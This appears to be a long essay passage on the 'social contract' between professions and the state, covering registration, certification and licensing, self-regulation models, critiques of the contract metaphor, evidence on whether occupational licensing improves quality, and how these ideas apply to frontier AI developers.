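# Social contracts between professions and the state under rapid technological change

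## Professions, licences and frontier AI developers

A profession is an occupation with specialised knowledge, controlled entry and enforced rules of conduct. Medicine, law and auditing are the standard examples. Their members have legal privileges that other workers lack. Doctors may prescribe restricted drugs, lawyers may represent other people in court, and auditors may sign the opinion on a listed company's accounts. One long-standing account describes a bargain in which a profession receives these privileges in return for competence, self-policing and public service. Writers on AI policy have recently applied this idea to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

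Many definitions of a profession include more than this. The American sociologist Paul Starr, quoted in *The Medical Professionalism of Korean Physicians*, also requires an orientation to service rather than profit, enshrined in a code of ethics. But if professions serve the public by definition, nobody can ask whether doctors or auditors actually do so, and much of the dispute about professions is over that question.

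Professional autonomy is a profession's freedom to set its standards, admit its members and judge their work. *Same same but different* summarises the view of the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who traces this autonomy to the individual practitioner, because specialised knowledge is of little use to a client unless the person who has it can judge each case independently. The profession's collective control over training and practice is distinct from this individual autonomy, and one can exist without the other. For example, a surgeon employed by a hospital may have little say over which operations she performs, while surgeons as a body still decide who becomes a surgeon.

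### A doctor in Ontario

A doctor in Ontario, for example, must first earn a medical degree, work for some years under supervision and pass examinations. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates the province's doctors, then enters her name on a public register, where patients can see any restriction on her practice. Registration allows her to perform acts that Ontario law forbids to most other people, including prescribing drugs and cutting below the skin. It also requires her to obtain consent before she treats anyone, keep what patients tell her confidential, and stay out of sexual relationships with them. If a patient complains, the College can investigate, and a tribunal can suspend her or remove her from the register, after which she can no longer lawfully perform those acts.

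Regulators of health workers elsewhere do much the same jobs. The World Health Organization's guide for governments, *Health practitioner regulation*, lists four: setting education standards, fixing minimum levels of competence and conduct, investigating complaints and imposing discipline, and telling the public who is regulated. The usual reason for regulating is that patients know less than practitioners. Mahat, Dhillon and colleagues (2023) write in *Health practitioner regulation and national health goals* that these systems exist to address this asymmetry and to reduce the risk of harm. A patient often cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, even afterwards, because many people recover despite poor treatment and some die despite excellent treatment.

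### Registration, certification and licensing

Governments can control an occupation more or less tightly, and their methods differ most clearly in what each one forbids. The economist Milton Friedman distinguished them this way in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which is still a convenient guide to them, whether or not one accepts his conclusions.

Registration requires people to be on an official list before they can work in an occupation. The authority must list anyone who gives a name and pays any fee. Friedman's example is the taxi driver who must display a number in the cab, so that a passenger he robs at night can use it to identify him.

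Certification is a formal finding that a person, firm or product meets a standard. Anyone may still do the work, and the law restricts at most the use of the title. When Friedman wrote, anyone in most American states could work as an accountant, but only someone who had passed a particular test could use the title certified public accountant (CPA). Private bodies can also certify, and Friedman gave magazine seals of approval and industrial testing laboratories as examples. *Re-imagining approaches for mental health and substance use health workforce regulation*, a 2025 study of Canada, describes how some counsellors and support workers join an association that keeps a register and hears complaints without statutory authority.

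A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority can withdraw it. An unlicensed surgeon commits an offence no matter how skilled he is or how honestly he describes himself.

In practice, arrangements shift from one of these to another, sometimes without a change of name. Friedman noticed that states were reserving more and more tasks for certified accountants, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence. Similarly, under what the Canadian study calls co-regulation, a government recognises an association's certificate, for instance as a condition of public funding, and a counsellor who depends on that funding then has little choice but to hold one. Usage of the terms also varies. *Design, delivery and effectiveness of health practitioner regulation systems*, a 2023 review, includes schemes that only reserve a title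 under "statutory registration", while in everyday speech a "registered" doctor is nearly always a licensed one.

*Health professional regulation in historical context* (Adams, 2020) compares the early medical statutes of Britain, Canada and the United States, which regulated the same occupation in different ways. The British act of 1858 created a General Medical Council to keep a register and gave registered doctors certain privileges, but it still let anyone practise medicine, which is closer to certification than to licensing. Ontario made unlicensed practice illegal in 1869, and Illinois did the same in 1877. Britain left practice open because a law that cut the number of practitioners might do no harm in a city but leave a remote district with none.

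Friedman thought that certification would nearly always be enough. Patients who cannot judge doctors for themselves could see which ones had passed the test, and anyone who still preferred an uncertified healer would have made his own choice. But Friedman also gave the example of an incompetent physician whose mistakes start an epidemic. Certification does not protect the people who catch the disease, because they never chose the physician. Friedman called this kind of harm a neighbourhood effect and allowed that it is the main argument for licensing that a believer in free contract has to take seriously. He still concluded that it was hard to see any case where licensing was justified and certification was not, which is difficult to square with his epidemic example.

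Licences also differ in whether they cover a person, a firm or a product. One course of tablets in an English hospital can depend on all three. The General Medical Council licenses the doctor who prescribes them. The Care Quality Commission registers the hospital, and this registration is in effect a licence because it is an offence to provide the care without it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency authorises the sale of the drug. Auditing in the United States has two of these layers. State boards license the individual accountant, and a firm that audits listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can refuse or revoke its registration.

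Whether an authority licenses a product, a person or a firm partly determines how often it must look again when the technology changes. With a product licence, the authority tests a fixed object before sale, and a changed object generally needs a fresh decision. With a personal licence, the authority tests someone's judgement and then trusts it in cases no examiner foresaw, so a doctor can adopt a new technique without asking permission. A firm's licence depends on its staff, premises, finances and internal checks, and can remain valid even if the firm completely changes what it sells.

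### Licence and mandate

The law is only part of what sets a profession apart. Everett Hughes, a sociologist at the University of Chicago in the mid-twentieth century, described an occupation's standing in terms of licence and mandate. Licence, in his sense, is permission to do work that other people may not do, and to make a living from it. It can come from statute or custom, and Hughes was interested in how much it covers. Doctors may handle poisons and think coolly about death, and priests may hear about sins that nobody would confess to a neighbour. Mandate is the authority to say how the work should be done, and to tell other people how to behave, and even how to think, about the matters it touches. Doctors have had a great deal of this authority. They direct nurses and technicians, decide among themselves whether a colleague has made a mistake, and tell patients what is wrong with them,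 sometimes against the patients' own accounts.

An occupation can claim a mandate without much of a licence. Howard Becker, a student of Hughes, played in Chicago dance bands in the 1940s and studied the musicians he played with. No law stopped other people from playing in dance halls, but the musicians held that only musicians could judge music, and they considered the audience's praise no better informed than its complaints. The audience, which paid for the music, did not recognise this mandate and asked for polkas.

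The main practical difference between a licence and a mandate is that a legislature can create or repeal a legal licence, whereas a mandate lasts only as long as laypeople go along with it. Hughes thought that social unrest often shows itself in attacks on the prerogatives of the leading professions. He was also wary of the word "profession" because he noticed how keen his students were to have it applied to their own lines of work, and he renamed his course on the professions "Sociology of Work".

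### From self-regulation to state regulation

Self-regulation, as Mahat and colleagues strictly define it, means that only members of a profession run the body that grants and withdraws its licences. Pure examples are now rare. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario is a reasonable present-day example, since doctors still hold a large share of the seats on its governing body, though members of the public sit there too. Even a profession with this much self-regulation gets its powers from the state, which can withdraw them. Adams recounts that the Ontario government created the college by statute in 1869 and gave it its powers. An earlier college, founded by statute in 1839, lasted only about a year, because the Royal College of Surgeons in London objected to the extent of its powers and Queen Victoria disallowed the legislation.

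The next model is supervised self-regulation, often called co-regulation, which Québec adopted in the early 1970s. More than forty professional orders, for doctors, engineers, accountants and others, admit and discipline their own members under the supervision of a public body, the Office des professions du Québec. Britain has also added supervision, and has gone further in reducing the professions' control over their own regulation. The Professional Standards Authority, which is accountable to parliament, reviews the decisions of nine health regulators (Mahat and colleagues' figure) on whether practitioners are fit to practise. Members of the regulators' councils used to be elected, but the government now appoints them, and half are laypeople.

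Regulation can fall between self-regulation and state regulation, and Australia's scheme for health professions does not fit neatly into either category. Governments appoint the national board for each profession, and a council of health ministers oversees the scheme, but practitioners make up between half and two thirds of each board, so the profession still does much of the judging.

At the far end, a government body does the work directly, as with Nepal's Medical Education Commission. The prime minister chairs it, with the ministers of health and education as co-chairs. It took over education and accreditation from the professional councils, and it runs a common entrance examination, accredits medical colleges and caps private colleges' fees. Its remit covers training but not discipline, though overseeing medical schools gives it much of the control over entry to medicine.

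Nobody can say with much confidence which of these forms protects patients best. The WHO guidance rests on a review of 410 journal articles and 426 items of grey literature (reports and papers published outside journals). *World Health Organization Guidance on Health Practitioner Regulation* (Badr, Bealchew, Benton and colleagues, 2024) reports that this review found only two published comparative studies of how the set-up of a regulatory system affects patient safety. Just over half of the articles came from five rich countries, and most of the literature was descriptive. The evidence therefore does not support recommending one of these models for a new industry on the grounds that it works in medicine.

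### The frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and answer a medical question. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. A company belongs to this group only while its models keep up. No federal statute in the United States requires a licence to train or release such a model. Unlike doctors, the engineers who build these models need no licence, and no tribunal can strike them off. Yet several of these companies publish their own rules on which dangers a model must be tested for and what safeguards its release requires. In Hughes's terms, they are claiming a mandate, though no state has yet licensed them to do the work.

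In 2026, governments and frontier AI developers were already settling terms for releasing models, with no licensing statute to guide them. The question first asked about doctors now applies to these developers for two reasons. First, developers hold knowledge that governments can't easily get. A patient knows less than the doctor, but a government can appoint other doctors to check on doctors, as Australia does. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies, in training data, internal test results and unreleased models. Governments can hire engineers, and some have, but those engineers still need the company's consent or a legal power to see it. Second, as in Friedman's epidemic, the harm can fall on people who were not customers. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the people harmed are patients who never used the model or accepted the developer's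 terms. Those patients can't protect themselves as a customer could, by reading a certificate and taking their business elsewhere.

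## What it means to call professional autonomy a bargain

Hughes's terms describe what a profession has, but they don't explain why a legislature or the public should let the profession keep it. The usual answer is that the profession gives something in return. Donald Schön, who studied professional education at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credited this idea to Hughes himself. In Schön's 1980s version, a profession gives society access to its knowledge on matters people care about deeply, and in exchange society gives it a mandate to control its field, considerable autonomy in practice and the right to decide who may join. Schön thought the bargain was already breaking down because the public had begun to doubt that the professions knew as much as they claimed.

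Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, call the arrangement a "grand bargain". They reason that because nobody can know everything, citizens and the state let a profession provide certain services, often exclusively, and trust it to act as gatekeeper to its own practical expertise. The longer definition in their 2015 book of the same name also requires professionals to keep their knowledge up to date, put clients' interests ahead of their own, and make their services affordable and accessible. Adding affordability is important because a competent and honest profession could still break this version of the bargain by charging more than most people can pay.

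Richard and Sylvia Cruess, physicians at McGill University, have written more than almost anyone else about medicine's contract with society. In *Professionalism and Medicine's Social Contract*, Cruess and Cruess (2014) credit Paul Starr with first describing the relationship as contractual, in 1982. Starr thought politics and markets were by then changing the contract. His book is an unlikely source for a theory of fair exchange, since most of it is a history of how American doctors turned their authority into income and political power.

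The British political scientist Rudolf Klein described a more specific bargain, made when the government set up the National Health Service (NHS) in the 1940s. He argued that the medical profession supported the new system in return for keeping its autonomy and privileged position. Other versions of the bargain usually require a profession to be competent and police itself, but these conditions play little part in Klein's. Patients benefited indirectly, because the health service might have failed if doctors had refused to work in it.

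*Professionalism, Communities of Practice, and Medicine's Social Contract* (Cruess and Cruess, 2020) has the most detailed list of terms, set out in a table. Patients and the public expect competent doctors, timely access, altruistic service, honesty, transparency, objective advice and attention to the public good, among other things. Doctors expect trust, enough autonomy to exercise judgement, self-regulation, a monopoly, a say in health policy, respect and money. An earlier list, in *Professionalism and Medicine's Social Contract with Society* (Cruess and Cruess, 2004), is a little different. It has doctors expecting a functioning health care system, which is missing from the later table, and it doesn't mention team care, which the later table includes. The later table also counts a balanced lifestyle among doctors' expectations, whereas in 2004 it was only a limit on how much altruism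 patients could ask for. The Cruesses compile these lists from published work on what doctors and patients want, which is a reasonable way to find out what they want but doesn't show that those things are terms of the contract.

### The argument and a free diagnostic tool

Most of these versions rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Some work requires knowledge that clients cannot judge for themselves.
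2. Because of this, neither market choice nor direct rule by officials protects clients well.
3. Practitioners can judge one another's work, and they will police it if their privileges depend on doing so.
4. The exchange of privileges for competence, self-policing and public service is fair to both sides.

If all four premises hold, the state has good reason to grant the profession autonomy. The autonomy is conditional, because the reason for it disappears if the profession stops policing itself. It is also open to revision, because the facts behind the premises can change.

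We can test the premises by imagining that those facts change. In 2017, researchers at Stanford described a system that could tell from a photograph whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Susskind and Susskind report that it was as accurate as leading dermatologists. Suppose someone offers such a tool free on a phone, and it is just as accurate in ordinary use.

A patient who photographs a mole with the tool is no better at judging the diagnosis than she was before, but other people can now judge it for her. A laboratory can run the tool on ten thousand photographs of lesions with known biopsy results and publish how often it misses a cancer. Few patients could find a comparable figure for their own dermatologist. The first premise therefore has to be narrowed to work that is hard for outsiders to measure as well as hard for clients to understand. Much of medicine is still like that, including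 the diagnosis of a patient whose only symptoms are tiredness and weight loss.

The second premise mostly fails for the mole. An official who can't tell a melanoma from a freckle can still check an error rate, much as drug regulators check trial results, and a patient can choose a tool by its score. Even without the tool, the premise overlooks mixed arrangements such as Australia's boards, where practitioners and laypeople sit together. Defenders of autonomy have to show that it protects patients better than those boards do, which is much harder than showing that it beats an unregulated market.

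The third premise requires practitioners to be able and willing to judge. Dermatologists could probably assess the tool better than anyone outside the company that made it, but they have less reason to assess it fairly, since it takes some of their work. If the law reserves diagnosis to registered doctors, they can keep the tool out without showing that it is inaccurate. A profession that fears losing its privileges has a reason to expel members who harm patients, but that fear gives it no reason to admit a cheap competitor.

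Self-policing also places a burden on individuals for a benefit that the whole profession shares. A surgeon who reports a careless colleague makes an enemy and may lose referrals, while the gain in reputation goes to every surgeon in the country, including those who kept quiet. All of them may want better policing and still leave it to someone else. Even Cruess and Cruess, who defend self-regulation, acknowledge documented failures in how medicine polices itself.

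The fourth premise requires the exchange to be fair, which depends on what each side would have had without it. Before the tool existed, a patient who paid a dermatologist got a diagnosis she couldn't have got more cheaply elsewhere. If dermatologists keep their exclusive right once the tool exists, she pays for something she could have had for free, and people who live far from any dermatologist may get no diagnosis at all. The dermatologist can reply that she trained for a decade on the understanding that the work would be hers, and this deserves some weight.

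The phrase "both sides" also leaves out people who are neither doctors nor patients, such as a nurse who could use the tool safely if the law allowed it, or the applicants whom medical schools used to turn away. Cruess and Cruess admit that medicine systematically excluded women and minorities for generations. A deal that suits the profession and the state can still be unfair to the people it shuts out.

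Dermatologists would still have to remove moles, notice the ones patients never photographed, and talk to patients about their results. The argument therefore supports autonomy for particular tasks, whereas a medical licence covers a whole occupation. A task can stop meeting the argument's premises long before anyone removes it from the licence.

### A deal that somebody struck

The word "bargain" can mean that a profession and the state made a deal, that they would have made one under fair conditions, or only that they behave as though they had. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so, although each claim needs different evidence.

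By a "regulative bargain", sociologists mean an actual deal. Keith Macdonald, in *The Sociology of the Professions* (1995), uses the phrase for the terms on which the state grants an occupation its monopoly. The evidence for such a deal is ordinary historical evidence of who met whom, what each side offered and what ended up in the statute. Some countries have plenty of it. Cruess and Cruess note that the medical profession took part in long negotiations before both Britain and Canada introduced their national health plans. Canada's provincial medical associations, which are unions or close to it, still negotiate for doctors.

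The United States has no central negotiation of this kind. When Cruess and Cruess were writing, well under a third of practising physicians belonged to the American Medical Association, the seemingly obvious body to represent them. They conclude that an American contract exists but is less well defined. If "contract" means an actual deal, it would be more natural to say that Americans have many small deals and no overall contract.

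Evidence that a deal took place does not show that it was a good one, since two companies that fix prices also have a deal. This is consistent with Macdonald's account because, like many sociologists of the professions, he saw the bargain as something an occupation seeks for its own income and status. One can accept his history and still reject the fourth premise entirely.

An actual deal also needs people who agreed to it. Doctors arguably agree when they join the profession. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Cruess and Cruess cite, argues that society negotiates an ideal of the good physician, and that new doctors must accept its obligations as a whole. Patients never join in this way. David Hume made the general objection in 1748, in response to the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep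 and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A patient with appendicitis is in much the same position, because refusing to deal with the medical profession could be fatal.

### A deal that people would accept

A hypothetical agreement avoids Hume's objection because it does not require actual consent. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would occupy in it. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and said little about professions, but others have extended his method to medicine. Daniels, for example, argues that people need health care to have a fair share of society's opportunities.

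The method can also help judge a licensing rule. Imagine someone who doesn't know whether she will be a surgeon or a farm labourer living a day's drive from the nearest hospital. She would probably agree to licensing if it kept dangerous surgeons out of operating theatres. She would be less keen if it also left the labourer without a doctor.

In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people know who they are. The test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, given that everyone is looking for principles that others could accept too. To apply it to the skin tool, one compares individuals' objections. If the law bans the tool, the labourer can object that nobody will find his melanoma in time. If the law allows it, a dermatologist can object that she loses part of her income. His objection is plainly stronger. But a bad tool might wrongly reassure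 someone else, who could then die of her cancer, and her objection is as strong as the labourer's. Her objection might well justify making every tool pass a test before sale, but that product licence wouldn't reserve the work for dermatologists.

Anyone who makes this kind of argument needs to know how people in different positions would fare under each set of rules, and minutes and statutes are of little use for that. The relevant evidence includes how many cancers dermatologists and the tool each miss, who can get an appointment, and what has happened in places with looser rules.

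A hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone by consent. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. A doctor who would have agreed, under fair conditions, to treat some poor patients for free has not promised to do so. If she has a duty to treat them, it comes from the reasons that would have led her to agree.

Robert Veatch, an American medical ethicist, combined hypothetical and actual agreements in *A Theory of Medical Ethics* (1981). He described a basic contract in which people settle the moral principles of their society, a contract between society and the profession that fixes the special duties of doctors, and a contract between one doctor and one patient. Each contract has to stay within the limits set by the broader ones. A doctor and a patient could agree, for example, that he will check his moles with a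 phone and see her only if the result worries him. They couldn't agree that she may let her training lapse, because she has a duty to society as well as to him to keep it current. Veatch mainly opposed the belief that doctors can write their own ethics. He argued that a code a medical association adopts by itself has no authority over patients, who took no part in it.

Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed a similar structure for business in *Ties That Bind* (1999). They argued that people agreeing to a hypothetical "macro" contract for economic life would leave firms, industries and professions free to make many of their own norms, within moral limits that apply everywhere. The norms these groups actually adopt are "micro" contracts. A norm counts as genuine only if most members accept it and they are free to object or leave.

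Suppose dermatologists agree never to act on a phone tool's result. If most of them freely accept this rule, it is a genuine norm of their group. But it also affects patients, who don't belong to the group, so the dermatologists' acceptance is not enough to justify it. Cruess and Cruess borrow this scheme and give health care its own micro contract, partly so that people can discuss care separately from everything else the state does.

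### Fair terms and bargaining power

Rawls and Scanlon use the idea of agreement to look for terms that everyone has reason to accept. People in real negotiations usually want the best terms they can get, and the results can be quite different.

Suppose that a deal between doctors and the public would produce benefits worth 100 in total, and that without one the doctors would have 40 and the public 20. The deal therefore adds 40. A standard solution in bargaining theory splits this gain equally, which leaves the doctors with 60 and the public with 40. Now suppose that the doctors can credibly threaten a boycott if there is no deal, which would leave them with 30 and the public with nothing. The gain from a deal is then 70, and an equal split gives the doctors 65 and the public 35. The threat has moved 5 from the public to the doctors without improving any patient's treatment. A negotiator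 for the doctors would call this a good result, but for Rawls or Scanlon, the ability to boycott is no reason why anyone should accept worse terms.

The bargain Klein describes over the NHS was at least partly the kind that negotiators strike, since the government needed the doctors and the doctors knew it. Cruess and Cruess think that medicine's leaders should restrain themselves in such talks. They argue that doctors have a fundamental duty to the public good, and that the public will change the profession's status if it believes doctors are abusing that status. The warning about status is advice on how to keep a strong position, so a profession strong enough to ignore public opinion could disregard it. The duty is a moral reason for restraint and would still apply to that profession.

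### An agreement among professionals

Michael Davis, an American philosopher who has written mostly about engineers, treats a profession's code of ethics as a contract among its members rather than with society. The members want to earn a living by serving a moral ideal, and to serve it better than law, the market and ordinary morality require. An engineer who refuses on her own to approve an unsafe design may lose her job to someone who will approve it. If engineers generally follow the same code, her employer will have trouble finding that person. Each engineer benefits when the others follow the code, so Davis argues that each owes it to the others to follow it too.

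Davis's best-known example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering at the company that made the booster rockets, at first opposed the launch. He gave way after another executive told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Davis thinks Lund had a duty to keep thinking as an engineer, because other engineers were relying on people in his position to do so.

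Many American engineers work in industry without a state licence. Most people would say they have professional duties, though the state has given them little in exchange for good behaviour. Davis can explain these duties, which are awkward for the idea of a bargain with society. His account does much less to explain exclusive rights. If dermatologists agree on a code, each has a reason to follow it, but their agreement gives the maker of a free diagnostic tool no reason to stay out of their business. Anyone who wants the law to keep the toolmaker out still needs something like the four premises.

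### Whether to drop the metaphor

The least demanding option is to treat the contract as a metaphor, which needs very little evidence because the relationship only has to resemble a contract in some useful way. Cruess and Cruess often do this, following a dictionary of philosophy that describes society as organised "as if" its members had made a contract. But a metaphor cannot establish that doctors deserve a monopoly or that a government has broken its word.

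The Cruesses don't always keep within these limits. In 2004 they concluded that a social contract "does exist" and that medicine could reasonably expect "certain deliverables" from society, although in 2014 they wrote that no formal contract exists in the legal sense.

In *It Is Time to Cancel Medicine's Social Contract Metaphor* (2017), the American physician John Harris argues that people have transferred features of real contracts to a relationship that lacks them, and that professionalism has become a bargaining chip as a result. Part of his case is historical. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, adopted in 1847, paired doctors' duties with patients' obligations, and the profession's duties with the public's obligations. According to Harris, the record doesn't show that the code was meant to create a contract, or that one ever arose, though the pairing makes it easy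 to see why people have read it as one. If he is right, Americans can't trace an actual bargain to 1847. His argument has no bearing on the deal that Klein described in Britain a century later.

Harris returned to the subject in a 2020 letter to *The Pharos*, a magazine for doctors, complaining that the metaphor encourages doctors to feel sorry for themselves because it implies that society owes them status and autonomy for behaving well. A New York surgeon had remarked as early as 1860 on how constantly his colleagues complained about their lot. Harris suggested that a doctor's obligations might come down to the Golden Rule, like everyone else's. That rule would cover honesty and kindness, but it doesn't help a legislature decide who should be allowed to prescribe morphine. Perhaps for this reason, he didn't reject contract theory altogether. He recommended Rawls and, as a practical starting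 point, Donaldson and Dunfee, whom the Cruesses also cite.

Lynette Reid, a Canadian philosopher, had already made a broader objection in *Medical Professionalism and the Social Contract* (2011). She accepts that the metaphor can prompt doctors to think about their privileges and responsibilities, but she objects to treating it as a theory. A contractor negotiates as an equal with something to trade, and a patient without money or a woman whom every medical school had rejected was never in that position. Reid argues that reasoning from the contractor's position creates blind spots about privilege. It can also make existing arrangements look like terms that everyone has accepted, so that people become less likely to negotiate new ones.

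She also objects that a contract makes duties conditional. If doctors owe care because of an agreement, they may start to ask what they are getting in return when they ought to be attending to the patient. A man who arrives at a hospital with a heart attack has the same claim to treatment whether or not the government has just cut doctors' pay. Cruess and Cruess would agree, since they hold that a doctor's duty to individual patients must take priority. Yet in 2014 they also wrote that doctors may change their behaviour, for example by becoming more entrepreneurial, if society doesn't meet their legitimate expectations. That prediction is plausible, but contract language makes the change sound excusable.

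The Cruesses and the sociologist Frederic Hafferty replied to Harris in a 2017 letter, *"Social Contract" Remains a Useful Metaphor*, and Harris and Reid answered them. The Cruesses defend the metaphor more fully in a 2014 chapter. They argue that the word "contract" implies negotiation and makes clear that privileges come with obligations and that there will be consequences if either side fails the other. They also think the word helps in teaching, because students no longer respond to bare commandments and want to know why they must behave in a certain way. A medical school could test this by teaching two groups of students differently, but the chapter reports no such comparison.

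The Cruesses' best example of consequences comes from Britain, where the government took back some of the profession's power to regulate itself after ministers and the public came to believe that doctors had used it badly. But a legislature can take back a power it has delegated whether or not there was ever a contract. "Conditional delegation" would describe what happened equally well, without suggesting that the government owed doctors anything in return. Harris and Reid therefore seem to have the stronger argument about the metaphor. The Cruesses are still right that someone has to explain why privileges should come with obligations, and a hypothetical agreement can do that even though nobody signed it.

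### Who speaks for the public

In an actual negotiation, someone has to represent each side. Cruess and Cruess say that a medical association usually represents doctors, and that the government, or a body acting on its behalf, represents society. They add that neither side is united. Doctors disagree with their own associations, and generalists disagree with specialists. Society's side includes patients, the wider public, elected politicians, civil servants and hospital managers.

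A government that negotiates for the public also has interests of its own. In Britain it pays for most medical care, so it would like the care to be cheap. In Klein's bargain it wanted doctors to support its new health service. These aims may or may not match what patients want. Cruess and Cruess think that the needs of patients and of the wider public are generally similar. One reason to doubt this comes from their own earlier article, where they noted that resources a doctor devotes to one patient are no longer available for others. A patient with a rare cancer may want a very expensive drug, while other people may prefer to spend the money on a children's ward. The government has to choose between them, and it can say that it is acting for the public whichever it chooses.

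Elections are a weak check on these choices. A voter can't support a party's tax policy and reject its agreement with the medical association. Doctors always care about the details of that agreement and have an organisation to argue for them, while most voters think about medical regulation only when something has gone badly wrong. Children and future patients have no vote. Lay members of regulatory bodies are supposed to help, and Cruess and Cruess say the public now expects a significant number of them. But where the government appoints them, as in Britain, patients have no more say in choosing them than in choosing the minister.

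The bargain is less clear in the United States, because companies play a large part in setting its terms. Cruess and Cruess report that writers have called American doctors "double agents", because their duties to patients conflict with their legal obligations to employers or insurers. An insurer can change how doctors treat millions of people, although it has no claim to represent the public.

A government's signature is good evidence that a regulative bargain exists, but much weaker evidence that the terms are fair to patients who had no say in them. Judging fairness requires looking at the quality of the care patients get and what they pay for it.

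## Whether the public gets its side of the exchange

Economists have tried to find out whether exclusive rights improve the work the public gets, mostly by comparing the quality and price of licensed work in American states with different rules. Many sociologists would not expect an improvement, because they think professions won their privileges by means other than a fair exchange.

### Closure and prestige

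Sociologists say that a group practises closure when it keeps an opportunity for its own members by shutting other people out. In one of the best-known accounts of how professions do this, *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that occupations organised themselves to turn scarce knowledge into income and status. They standardised their training, so that clients could tell members from outsiders, and persuaded the state to hold back their competitors. Freidson had argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that American doctors owed their autonomy to powerful patrons, whom they had convinced of the value of their work. He later came to prefer professional control to control by markets or managers.

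Closure is compatible with good work. Members of an occupation who want to keep its numbers down have a reason to demand long training, which may well improve the work of those who complete it.

American doctors' campaign against midwives in the early twentieth century shows how closure can work. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors and health officials blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection that caused about half of all deaths in childbirth. Yet studies from the time found that doctors' patients died at higher rates than those of trained midwives. Doctors may have had harder cases, but they also carried infections from other patients to births on their hands and clothes. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others settled for licensing and supervision. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had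 little political power to resist. Several of the new laws forbade midwives to use forceps or give drugs, which left difficult births to doctors.

Prestige is another possible explanation. People like dealing with high-status experts and tend to defer to them, so a profession might get its privileges without offering much in return. This would explain why patients often prefer a doctor for routine care that a nurse could give equally well, and why clients rarely ask a lawyer for a record of results. It also fits the behaviour of wealthier American women, who were already leaving midwives for doctors because they thought doctors were more competent. But a patient who can't tell a good nurse from a bad one may sensibly choose a doctor to be safe. Prestige is also a poor explanation for the licensing of barbers and truck drivers, which is universal or nearly so in the United States (Kleiner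 and Soltas, 2022, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*).

### Whether licensing improves the work

Whatever the doctors' motives were, licensing midwives seems to have saved lives. Anderson and colleagues collected 1,296 state-years of death records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states adopted midwife licensing. They compared the change in maternal deaths in states that adopted a licence with the change in states that did not, allowing for differences in clean water, the supply of doctors and long-run trends. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or roughly 50 per 100,000 births, based on the average of 648 for the whole period. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If licensing left that share unchanged, deaths among their patients fell by about 18 per cent.

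If general improvements in hygiene explained the effect, deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus outside childbirth should also have fallen, but Anderson and colleagues found no sign that they fell with the midwifery laws. The effect was larger in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, and in states that required a diploma from a recognised school of midwifery.

Many of these licences were easy to get. Mississippi set no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. Elsewhere a midwife could often qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse in keeping her hands clean and calling a doctor when something went wrong. The number of professional midwives did not noticeably fall, although the census is a poor record of the relatives and neighbours who occasionally helped at births.

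Before these laws, anyone could work as a midwife. Most later research has looked at the effects of stricter rules in occupations that states already regulate. Prices are usually higher under stricter rules, and quality is much the same. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of American Air Force recruits by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, who found that recruits from states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than the others. Kleiner and Kudrle also found some evidence that basic dental work cost more in those states.

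Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, found something similar for home repairs. They studied more than a million requests for plumbers, painters and other tradespeople on a large American website, and scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation, based on fees, exams and training requirements. Oregon's pest controllers and Rhode Island's plumbers both had to pass two exams, but the pest controllers paid $206 in fees, while the plumbers paid $737 and needed five years' experience. A difference in strictness of about that size raised the price customers paid by roughly 3 per cent, and by more than 20 per cent for jobs over $1,000. It made no detectable difference to how many customers gave five stars or used the website again.

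The customers paid little attention to licences. The website took a few days to check a tradesperson's licence before displaying a badge. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, but a first review did. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 per cent of people who had recently bought home repairs gave the licence as one of their top three reasons for choosing a tradesperson. Some of them may have assumed that every tradesperson had one.

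These results are less contradictory than they look, because customers can judge a painter much better than a woman in 1910 could judge a midwife. An untrained midwife typically attended one or two births a year. At the average death rate of about one mother in 154, a midwife who attended two births a year would lose a patient about once in 77 years, so nobody could have learned from experience whether she was more dangerous than average. A painter does many jobs a year, and most of his mistakes are visible. Online reviews also make his record available to strangers, and in 2024 Farronato and colleagues reported some evidence that consumers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

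The two studies also measured different things. A homeowner can see that the lights work but not whether the wiring could start a fire in ten years, so she will probably give the electrician five stars either way. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss hidden dangers, harm to other people and very rare but serious mistakes. Their study is good evidence that stricter rules don't improve what customers can see, but much weaker evidence about whether they improve safety.

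Finally, a licence may change who can practise without changing how well they do it, and in some places licensing has increased supply. Kiser estimates from American birth records for 1989 to 2021 that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. The change had little detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies. Women who chose home births gained an option they wanted, which is a benefit, but not the improvement in quality that defenders of licensing usually promise.

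### Whether the improvement is worth the price

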